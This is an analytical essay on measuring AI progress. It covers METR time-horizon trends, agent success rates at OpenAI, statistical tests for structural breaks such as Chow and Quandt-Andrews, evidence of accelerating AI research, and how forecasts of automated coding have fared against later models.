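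Developers who refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI can bias the result in the same direction, if they benefit most from it. The bias would grow as AI improves, since more developers would have more tasks they don't want to do by hand. A series of such trials could then show little progress while AI was becoming much more useful.

Parallel work causes a different error. Many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which METR says complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. For example, a developer who needs an hour for each task alone might set agents to work on three tasks together and finish them all after 90 minutes. Each task would seem to take 50% longer, even though the developer finished three hours of work in half the time. METR is changing the design of its trials and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of the records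 coding agents leave.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI can observe a large amount of real work without asking anyone to give up AI. In November 2026 it published estimates of how often its researchers' coding agents complete tasks without human help, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

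| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. These two rates are not a breakdown of the 46%, because they cover a different period and perhaps different task lengths.

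They do give a sense of how much the mix could matter. Imagine that researchers delegate only these two kinds of task and that both success rates stay fixed:

| Share of monitoring tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 60% | 57% |

Each ten-point increase in the share of monitoring adds 5.4 points to the overall rate. If that share rose from zero to 40%, the overall rate would almost double, similar to the actual increase from 23% to 46%, even if agents didn't get better at anything.

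The mix of tasks inside OpenAI did change. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and by August monitoring and technical help had grown notably. That shift would raise the overall success rate. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would probably lower the success rate, both overall and within any band of task lengths. A 40-point shift towards one easy kind of task also seems unrealistically large, so better agents probably account for much of the increase. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't separate the effect of better agents from that of a changing mix. It could separate them by applying October's success rate for each kind of task to March's mix.

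Reporting the two length bands separately already removes the distortion caused by changes in the mix of shorter and longer tasks. Suppose 80% of the tasks in March were in the shorter band and 80% of those in October were in the longer one. The combined success rate would have risen by only 16 points, from 21% to 37%, even though the success rate within each band rose by more, 23 points in one and 22 in the other.

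The definition of success matters as well. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would more than double the number of successes in that band. The analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the results of those tasks are mostly hard to check, the success rate describes the easily checked part of the work.

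Anthropic uses yet another definition. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so an eight-hour task counts eight times as much as a one-hour task. There is no sensible way to convert between this 26% and OpenAI's 46%, even though both describe AI research at a leading company.

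#### Different users

People are also diverging in how much work they give to agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September, while the 90th-percentile figure was $23,000, up 105%, according to EconoTimes. The 90th-percentile figure therefore rose from about 7.6 times the median to 9.6 times. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, and money spent on agents is a poor measure of useful output.

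OpenAI's outside customers have a different mix of tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. About 81% had made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, but only 26% had made one estimated to take more than eight hours. Non-developers were the fastest-growing group. OpenAI's internal success rates may be very different from these users' success rates, even with the same agent.

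### Benchmarks of paid work

Another approach is to build benchmarks from paid work, so that the score needs less conversion. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and professionals compare each model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents whole freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

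Both scores are now far out of date, but they measure AI systems from the same few months and differ by a factor of almost 20. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and often involved several kinds of file. GDPval tasks came with the necessary material and required a single piece of work. A forecaster converting "performance on paid work" into automated jobs would have needed very different discounts for the two.

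The standard for accepting work may affect success rates more than the occupation does. In the office-work study by Mertens and colleagues, success rates for architecture and engineering and for healthcare support were only 13 points apart. On the same software tasks, success rates were 24 points lower when maintainers judged the work than when automated tests did. METR suspects a similar problem with GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval with automated grading. Hong's results on Epoch AI's real tasks showed that newer models haven't removed the gap between benchmarks and employment either.

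### Forecasting with a fixed discount

A forecaster may not need to know how much to discount benchmark scores if the discount stays the same. In METR's 2025 study, the agent made decent but incomplete progress on documentation, code quality and other goals that tests don't capture. METR raises the possibility that performance on those goals could be improving as fast as performance on the tests, but from a lower level.

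If the horizon for real work were always a seventh of the benchmark horizon, it would stay 2.8 doublings behind, or about ten months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports. The benchmark's growth rate would then be a good guide to the growth rate of useful work.

METR's merge study offers some support for a constant ratio between maintainer acceptance and the test pass rate. Acceptance rose more slowly than the pass rate, as a constant ratio below one predicts. A straight line through the five models' pass rates rises by about 28 percentage points a year. If maintainers always accepted 0.57 times as many solutions as passed the tests, acceptance would rise by 16 points a year, or 12 points less. METR measured a shortfall of 9.6 points, and the difference from 12 is well within the margin of error. The pooled data are compatible with a constant ratio over the 15 months studied.

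The ratio works less well from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of solutions that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many solutions that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed just three more than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. A forecaster using a fixed ratio would have expected most of the useful progress to come with Opus 4, but most of it came with Sonnet 4.5.

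A fixed ratio of success rates can't last indefinitely either. If a model passed every test, a ratio of 0.57 would still limit it to 57% of the human acceptance rate, and there is no reason to expect such a ceiling. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems with code quality. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

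*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that a benchmark may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another, because a small step in the score can be a large step in real capability or the reverse. If so, a growth rate calculated from scores has no fixed meaning. In the merge study even the order changed. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 by the tests, but a shorter one by the maintainers' judgement. Those horizons are rough, so this only hints that the order can't be trusted.

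OpenAI's figures allow another rough test, on much newer models. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The horizons themselves differ much more than the doubling times. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, which is 18 times the October figure.

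The two horizons measure different things. OpenAI counts only successes without human help, its mix of tasks changed, and the March figure is an extrapolation below both bands. If both doubling times are taken at face value, the discount nearly doubles each year. Going from 2.2 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take just over six doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate and 31 months at OpenAI's.

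## Tests for a break in the trend

The estimates of 22 and 31 months both assume that a past growth rate will continue, but growth rates can differ between periods as well as between domains. If AI improved slowly until some date and quickly afterwards, a single line fitted to all the data would underestimate the recent growth rate, which is the one forecasts depend on. Statisticians call such a change a structural break. With only a dozen models, chance can make a steady trend look as if it changed, so an apparent break needs a test.

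### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst first fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line, which gives *S*₁. The analyst then splits the data at the suspected date, fits a separate line to each part and adds up the squared distances again, which gives *S*₂. The test compares the two:

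$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/k}{S_2/(n-2k)}$$

*n* is the number of models, and each line has *k* = 2 parameters, a level and a slope. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so *F* compares the improvement per extra parameter with the scatter that remains.

In an invented example, one line fitted to the logarithms of 12 models' time horizons leaves a total squared error of 1.2, and two lines leave 0.6, so *F* is (0.6/2) / (0.6/8), or 4.0. If there is no break and the scatter follows a bell curve, chance would produce an *F* of at least 4.0 about 6% of the time. The result therefore falls just short of the usual 5% standard, which requires an *F* of 4.46. With 24 models, halving the error would give an *F* of 10, and chance would produce an *F* that large only about once in a thousand tries.

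A high *F* doesn't always mean that growth has sped up. The two lines don't have to meet, so a single jump in the level can produce a high *F* even if the doubling time stays the same. The test also assumes that the errors for different models are independent. The models METR tests all attempt the same tasks, so if tasks of a certain length happen to be easy, the trend will bend around when the leading models reach that length.

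### Searching for the date

The value of 4.46 applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. With 12 models and at least three on each side, there are seven places to split the series. An analyst who tries all seven and reports the largest *F* has seven chances of a false alarm. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would exceed 4.46 about 30% of the time. The tests share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

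In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed using the largest *F*, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how high it has to be to indicate a break in a long series. With two parameters and a search over the middle 70% of the data, *F* has to reach about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a date fixed in advance. For the 12 models, a cruder rule allows each of the seven tests a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% however much the tests overlap. That requires an *F* of 9.8, which means the two lines have to cut the squared error by 71%, compared with 53% for a date fixed in advance.

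Andrews's critical values are unreliable for AI trends because the series are short and the explanatory variable is release date, which rises steadily, a case his theory excludes. Analysts can instead simulate many series that follow a single line, with scatter like that in the real data, and repeat the whole search for the largest *F* on each one. The *p*-value is the share of simulated series whose largest *F* is at least as high as that of the real data.

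Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method fits a line to every possible stretch of consecutive points and computes its squared error, then finds the set of stretches with the lowest total error for one break, two breaks and so on. The search is quick because the best placement of two breaks always combines a final stretch with the best single break in the points before it. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst adds them one at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit no more than searching for a break date would by chance. With 12 models and at least three in each stretch, there can be at most three breaks, which leaves only three points for each line. Most AI series are too short to support more than one break.

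### The suspected change in 2024

METR's original study already suggested that growth had sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, then the newest model, was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). Models from 2024 alone had a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period. But only seven leading models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster rate. Anyone who splits the series at 2024 because the plot seems to bend there has also chosen the break date by looking at the data.

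Later models avoid this problem because they came out after Kwa and colleagues had raised the possibility. METR's update on 20 November 2026 came 583 days after o3's release on 16 April 2025. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, doubling every 207 days gives 13 hours by the update, and doubling every 143 days gives 31 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. That figure comes from the newer tasks, but the slower rate looks clearly too low.

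Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their capability scores, which draw on many benchmarks. Their program fits two connected trends and the date of the break between them. The fitted break is in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. Under their formula for converting scores into horizons, the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the speed-up was about 1.7 times. The two sources cover many of the same models, so neither independently confirms the other.

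Ho and colleagues also simulated how quickly such a program could detect a change. They generated artificial models whose capabilities grew steadily until 2027 and then grew faster, gave them scores on artificial benchmarks, and tried to recover the change from the scores. With moderate noise, the program detected a doubled pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when a quarter of them did. The size of the speed-up made little difference to detection time.

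This fast detection comes with a high rate of false alarms. When the artificial models did not speed up at all, the program still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has recently doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the program never missed a real change. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

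The simulations also had more data than most evaluators do. One typical setting had 600 models over ten years, and each model had scores on about a quarter of 30 benchmarks. A benchmark with a handful of new models a year would take longer to show a change of the same size.

### TasteVal and the end of 2025

A test of a narrower ability gives a stronger result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight machine-learning research problems, the model proposes experiments and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs them. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. If the best human expert needs 20 hours to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

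The compute multiplier of leading models had been doubling every 14 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54). Since December 2025 it has doubled every three months (1.7 to 5.0). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, so it is more efficient than the best expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn searched for the break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest *F* was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand gave an *F* that high. Their *p*-value therefore accounts for their having searched many dates. They also let the date vary when calculating the interval for the new doubling time. Fixing the date at 11 December would have narrowed the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months. The date is uncertain, since only 48% of their resampled datasets put the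 break at GPT-5.2, though most of the others put it at a nearby release.

A second measure from the same experiments, the performance multiplier, shows why the correction matters. It compares a model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how quickly the model reached it. The largest *F* for this measure was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. With 17 models in the fit, the ordinary Chow table would give a *p*-value of about 0.8%, which looks like strong evidence of a break. After allowing for the search over dates, Jaffe and Sherburn got 12%, so they kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

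The same models sped up sharply on one measure but not clearly on the other, perhaps partly because a given gain in score counts for more computing time near the expert's level. The performance multiplier rose by 13% both from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 (from 0.53 to 0.60) and from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, but the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.75 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The figures for individual models have wide margins of error, so this is only suggestive. If this holds generally, some of the acceleration comes from the unit of measurement, much as a flat success curve shortened the doubling time for office work.

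The break is fairly robust in other ways. At least 91% of the resampled datasets still showed a break under nearly every change to the analysis, and 82% showed one when the two newest models were excluded. The new doubling time also hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn fitted one continuous line that bends at the break, so a jump between two separate lines doesn't fully explain the result. However, every model faced the same eight tasks, all quick to score.

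They also plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the release date. If research skill had kept pace with general capability, this plot would have no break, however fast both were growing. This plot also breaks at GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.003). Before that model, each doubling of the multiplier took 15.7 index points, and since then it has taken 4.6. Converting index scores into research skill based on the older models would therefore have badly underestimated the research skill of the newer ones.

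### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis adds at least as much uncertainty as random error. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

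The evidence on causes is harder for outsiders to assess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing more of the research, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

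The cause of a break matters for a forecast because a one-off improvement in training methods could give a new, steady growth rate, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make growth keep accelerating. But a steady rate after the break wouldn't show which cause was responsible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI would have to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at double its earlier pace. She estimates that doubling the overall pace at first required making researchers four to nine times as productive, and that the figure may now be about ten.

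### Smooth curves and plateaus

If the logarithm of the time horizon follows a smooth, accelerating curve, two straight lines will fit much better than one, and the Chow test will indicate a break even though the trend never changed abruptly. For 12 evenly spaced models that lie exactly on a quadratic curve, splitting the series in the middle gives an *F* of 67.5. Noise in real data lowers *F*, but a significant result still shows only that a single straight line is wrong. TasteVal's scan has the same limitation, since it also compares two lines with one.

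Moss used his item-response model to compare four smooth curves for ability on METR's second task suite: constant growth, accelerating growth (a quadratic), a flexible power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts diverged. The dates below are for 50% success, with 95% intervals.

| Growth of ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
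| Constant rate | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising curves give dates less than a year apart for month-long tasks, with overlapping intervals, and more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. Whether AI reaches either length at all depends on which curve is correct, and the data were not enough to determine that. Moss did not fit a trend with a break, but when he added METR's older models, he found a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The kink comes roughly where the data from the second suite begin, so joining the two suites may exaggerate it. Joining them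 can't be the only cause, because growth had also sped up within the first suite.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued in February 2026 that a plateau could be close. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, was in June 2025. They also proposed a model that splits the horizon *h* into two parts:

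$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here *b* is the capability of the base model and *r* is the contribution of training it to reason step by step, which is zero for models without such training. Both are S-curves over the release date *d*, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set their scale. Because the parts multiply, reasoning can keep total growth roughly exponential while the base model levels off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

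The S-curves fitted better by the measure Ge and colleagues used, but that measure favours S-curves. They compared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. A curve that makes GPT-2's two-second horizon 100 times too long adds only about 11 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while missing GPT-5's horizon by 15% adds more than 400. Which curve fits best therefore depends on the last few models and hardly at all on the long exponential rise before them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their model has more parameters, and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it.

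Later models have far exceeded the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. This one had its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, so its ceiling was about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model in the paper's data, had a horizon of nearly five hours, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 a few months later was 12 hours.

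The two-part model allowed more growth. Extending METR's trend from GPT-2 at a doubling every 196 to 207 days gives a horizon of five to eight hours in July 2026, when the two projections diverge. By then both S-curves were past their inflection points, so each could at most double again. This puts the ceiling below about 30 hours, and probably far below, since the base model's curve had been flattening for 19 months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours exceeds that ceiling. The newer tasks make the comparison rough, but the plateau did not arrive when predicted. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in November 2026, and Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half that of METR's original trend.

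This doesn't refute the broader idea that progress consists of overlapping S-curves. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves looks roughly exponential until the last one levels off. Their forecast assumed no new breakthrough comparable to reasoning, though one may have arrived. But without an independent way to recognise a breakthrough, the theory fits continued growth as easily as a plateau, so it is little help in forecasting dates.

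### Separating a break from a changing mix

A pooled trend can also bend because the mix of models changes. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argues that this explains much of the pattern in the Epoch index. The best score began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models started improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models kept their earlier pace until late 2025, when their growth roughly doubled and they took the lead. The leading score is not now rising four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the whole industry had doubled its pace twice.

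On this reading, the speed-up at Anthropic could be the same shift to large-scale training in reasoning that OpenAI made a year earlier. That would also help explain why the speed-up since October 2025 fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

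Different break dates could produce the same gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose one developer improves by 1 point a year until the end of June 2024 and by 2 points a year afterwards, while another improves by 1.2 points a year until the end of September 2025 and by 2.4 afterwards. Each doubles its pace once. Between March 2024 and September 2025, the first averages about 1.8 points a year and the second 1.2, for a joint average of 1.5. After September 2025, the joint average is 2.2. The pooled speed-up is only a factor of about 1.5, even though the second developer's pace doubled, because the first had already sped up during most of the baseline period.

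The timing fits nostalgebraist's account but doesn't identify the cause. METR's view that AI assistance now explains most of the acceleration rests largely on redacted evidence. A delayed change in training could also have started the acceleration, with AI assistance now sustaining it. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't apply Anthropic's factor of two to the whole industry.

Revenue gives a simpler example of a changing mix. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate had changed. But the changing mix can't explain all of the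 acceleration. Anthropic did not yet have most of the revenue, and even with equal shares those rates give at most about 6.3-fold annual growth, so at least one company must have been growing faster than its earlier trend.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also make a steady trend appear to break. For example, horizons might double every six months on two kinds of task but always be four times as long on the first kind. If an evaluator moves over one year from an even mix to only the first kind, the average horizon (on a logarithmic scale) gains two doublings from real progress and one from the new mix, so it appears to double every four months. Once the mix stops changing, the doubling time returns to six months, whereas a real break would last. However, if horizons doubled faster on the first kind than on the second, the pooled trend would stay faster after the switch, even though progress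 had not sped up on either kind.

To rule out such effects, analysts can give each group its own trend and test for a change within the groups:

$$y = a_g + b_g\,d + c\,\max(0,\ d-d_0)$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of a model's horizon (or its index score), *a* and *b* are the starting level and growth rate for group *g* (a developer or a kind of task), and *d*₀ is the date of the suspected break. The number *c* is the change in growth within the groups after that date. If only the mix changed, *c* should be close to zero. If developers sped up at different times, each needs its own *d*₀, because a single date would blur the changes together.

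This test works only if each group has results on both sides of the break, so evaluators who introduce a new suite need to run older models on it, as METR did for models back to 2023. The test also needs more data than a pooled test because each group adds two parameters. With four developers and three or four models from each, little data would be left to estimate *c* precisely, and partial pooling can help only to a limited extent.

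Once someone has proposed a date for the break, new models offer a cleaner test because it needs no correction for searching over possible dates. TasteVal's break should be easy to check this way. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will reach about 9 for the best model within six months of Opus 5.5. At the old rate of one doubling every 14 months, it would reach only about 3.

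## Forecasts and safety thresholds that rest on one constant

New models can test a whole forecast as well as a proposed break. Enough have come out since March 2025 to check the forecasts built on METR's time horizon, most of which depend on a single doubling time. AI companies also use a single rate of progress in their safety policies to decide when automated AI research requires stronger safeguards.

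### Four forecasts and their constants

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Their central date was mid-2029, and their 80% interval began in mid-2028 (the paper gives its end as both mid-2030 and mid-2031). They calculated the interval by randomly varying the tasks, runs, models, weights and human times in their data. They left out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which they thought accounted for most of the true uncertainty.

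The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, cited the roughly tenfold annual growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be about three years away. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

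The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using such an AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used METR's horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

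In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) used METR's trend to ask when companies might build their own software instead of buying it. They stress that their dates apply to benchmark tasks and do not predict when customers will leave their suppliers.

| Forecast | Constant | Estimated on | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Doubling every 207 days | METR's first suite, models from 2019 to 2025 | Month-long software tasks |
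| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Tenfold growth a year | METR's results for models since 2024 | AGI |
| AI Futures Project | Doubling every 4 or 4.5 months at present | METR's results and the forecasters' judgement | All coding at an AI company |
| Malo and colleagues | Doubling every 129 days | METR's second suite, leading models since 2023 | Software tasks of up to a working year |

Two of these forecasts extrapolate only to longer software tasks. The other two also depend on progress on METR's tasks carrying over to work that METR doesn't test.

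### The record so far

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon when METR announced its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. Starting from that model's 59 minutes and release date, we can calculate what METR's two growth rates implied for later models:

| Model and release date | Forecast, 207-day doubling | Forecast, 143-day doubling | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 3.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
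| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 7.1 hours | 17.4 hours |

Horizons forecast from the long-run rate were too short by a factor of two after nine months and by more than four after 13. The faster rate gave closer forecasts, but they were also too short. METR measured the last two models on its second suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The change of suite is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap, though.

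The forecast for month-long tasks will probably be too late as well. Faisal puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about a working week, or 40 hours. A working month is 167 hours, just over two doublings more. Even if growth fell back to one doubling every 207 days, a model would reach 167 hours around November 2027, before the forecast's 80% interval begins. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, a model would reach it in spring 2027. Astra's horizon also exceeds the 24 hours that Cotra forecast for the end of 2026.

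Malo and colleagues' faster trend has been more accurate so far than their slower one, which was fitted to models since 2019. The faster trend predicted a working-week horizon around December 2026 and a working-month horizon around September 2027. The slower trend predicted a working-week horizon in November 2027. Astra reached a working-week horizon about three months earlier than the faster trend predicted.

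Malo and colleagues also ran a more systematic test in October 2026. They fitted a trend to the horizons of leading models from 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict the horizons of eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6. This is good evidence that the earlier rate was too slow for METR's tasks, but the eight results aren't independent. If the fitted slope is too low, all the later models will tend to lie above the line. The models also attempted the same tasks, so errors in those tasks affect all eight results.

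Errors in the human times for the longest tasks could account for part of the gap. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks had no human timings. A systematic error in the estimates would therefore distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR had put the later models' horizons at twice their true length, for example, the corrected ratio would be about 1.8.

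A test like this shows whether a growth rate from one period still holds in the next. It can't show whether the rate holds for other kinds of work, such as driving or office work, because both sets of results come from self-contained software tasks that a program can score. To check whether the rate holds in another domain, a forecaster would have to leave that domain out when fitting the trend, then predict its later results.

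The test also cannot show which tasks caused the error. Each model has a single horizon, which could have exceeded the forecast because models improved on everything or because they improved mainly at, say, optimisation and security. Those two explanations imply different forecasts for next year, and choosing between them requires results for each kind of task.

### Kwa's defence of the long-run slope

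Kwa has a good answer to much of the criticism of METR's graph. In the January note for METR, he explained that the study's main goals were to find the long-run slope (one doubling every six or seven months) and a rough date for when AI could do month-long tasks. The exact horizon of any one model mattered much less.

These forecasts can remain useful despite very large errors. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would add 3.3 doublings to the wait for month-long tasks, or a little under two years at 207 days per doubling. Kwa points out that it makes almost no difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the trend covers several orders of magnitude.

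The wide range of task lengths also limits the effect of errors that grow with task length. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled nearly 12 times. If the human times were correct for the shortest tasks but double what they should be for the longest, the true number would be nearly 11, and the doubling time would be only about 9% longer. Such errors matter much more when the range is narrower. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for its easiest tasks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

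Kwa also says that the data are insufficient for some analyses of smaller subsets. Creating the tasks and timing people on them was so expensive that the team did only as much as it needed for a robust overall result, though this still took more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Dividing the results by subject and length soon leaves only a handful of tasks in each group. A noisy difference between such groups is a poor reason to reject a slope estimated fairly well from the full dataset.

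One broad split, between more and less messy tasks, supports him. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both groups. One slope can describe groups that improve at the same rate, even if they start at different levels.

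I find this defence convincing for the slope from 2019 to early 2025, which is what Kwa set out to measure.

A 207-day doubling time is less well supported as a basis for forecasting a single later year, because growth has since sped up. Kwa notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, while a 207-day doubling time implies a factor of 2.5. The absolute length of the horizon also matters when the forecast is for another domain. If horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and both double every 207 days, computer use will reach a one-month horizon three to four years later.

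### A parameter that moves the date by 22 years

Kwa also warns about forecasts in which the doubling time changes. In the AI Futures model, a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing it can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate the parameter from.

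A simplified version shows why the date is so sensitive. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months, or simply *nT* if *r* = 1. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 11 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, all 11 take about 50 months at a constant pace. They take 31 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and 83 months if each is 10% slower. (The real model relates horizons to effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so its dates also depend on how fast that grows.)

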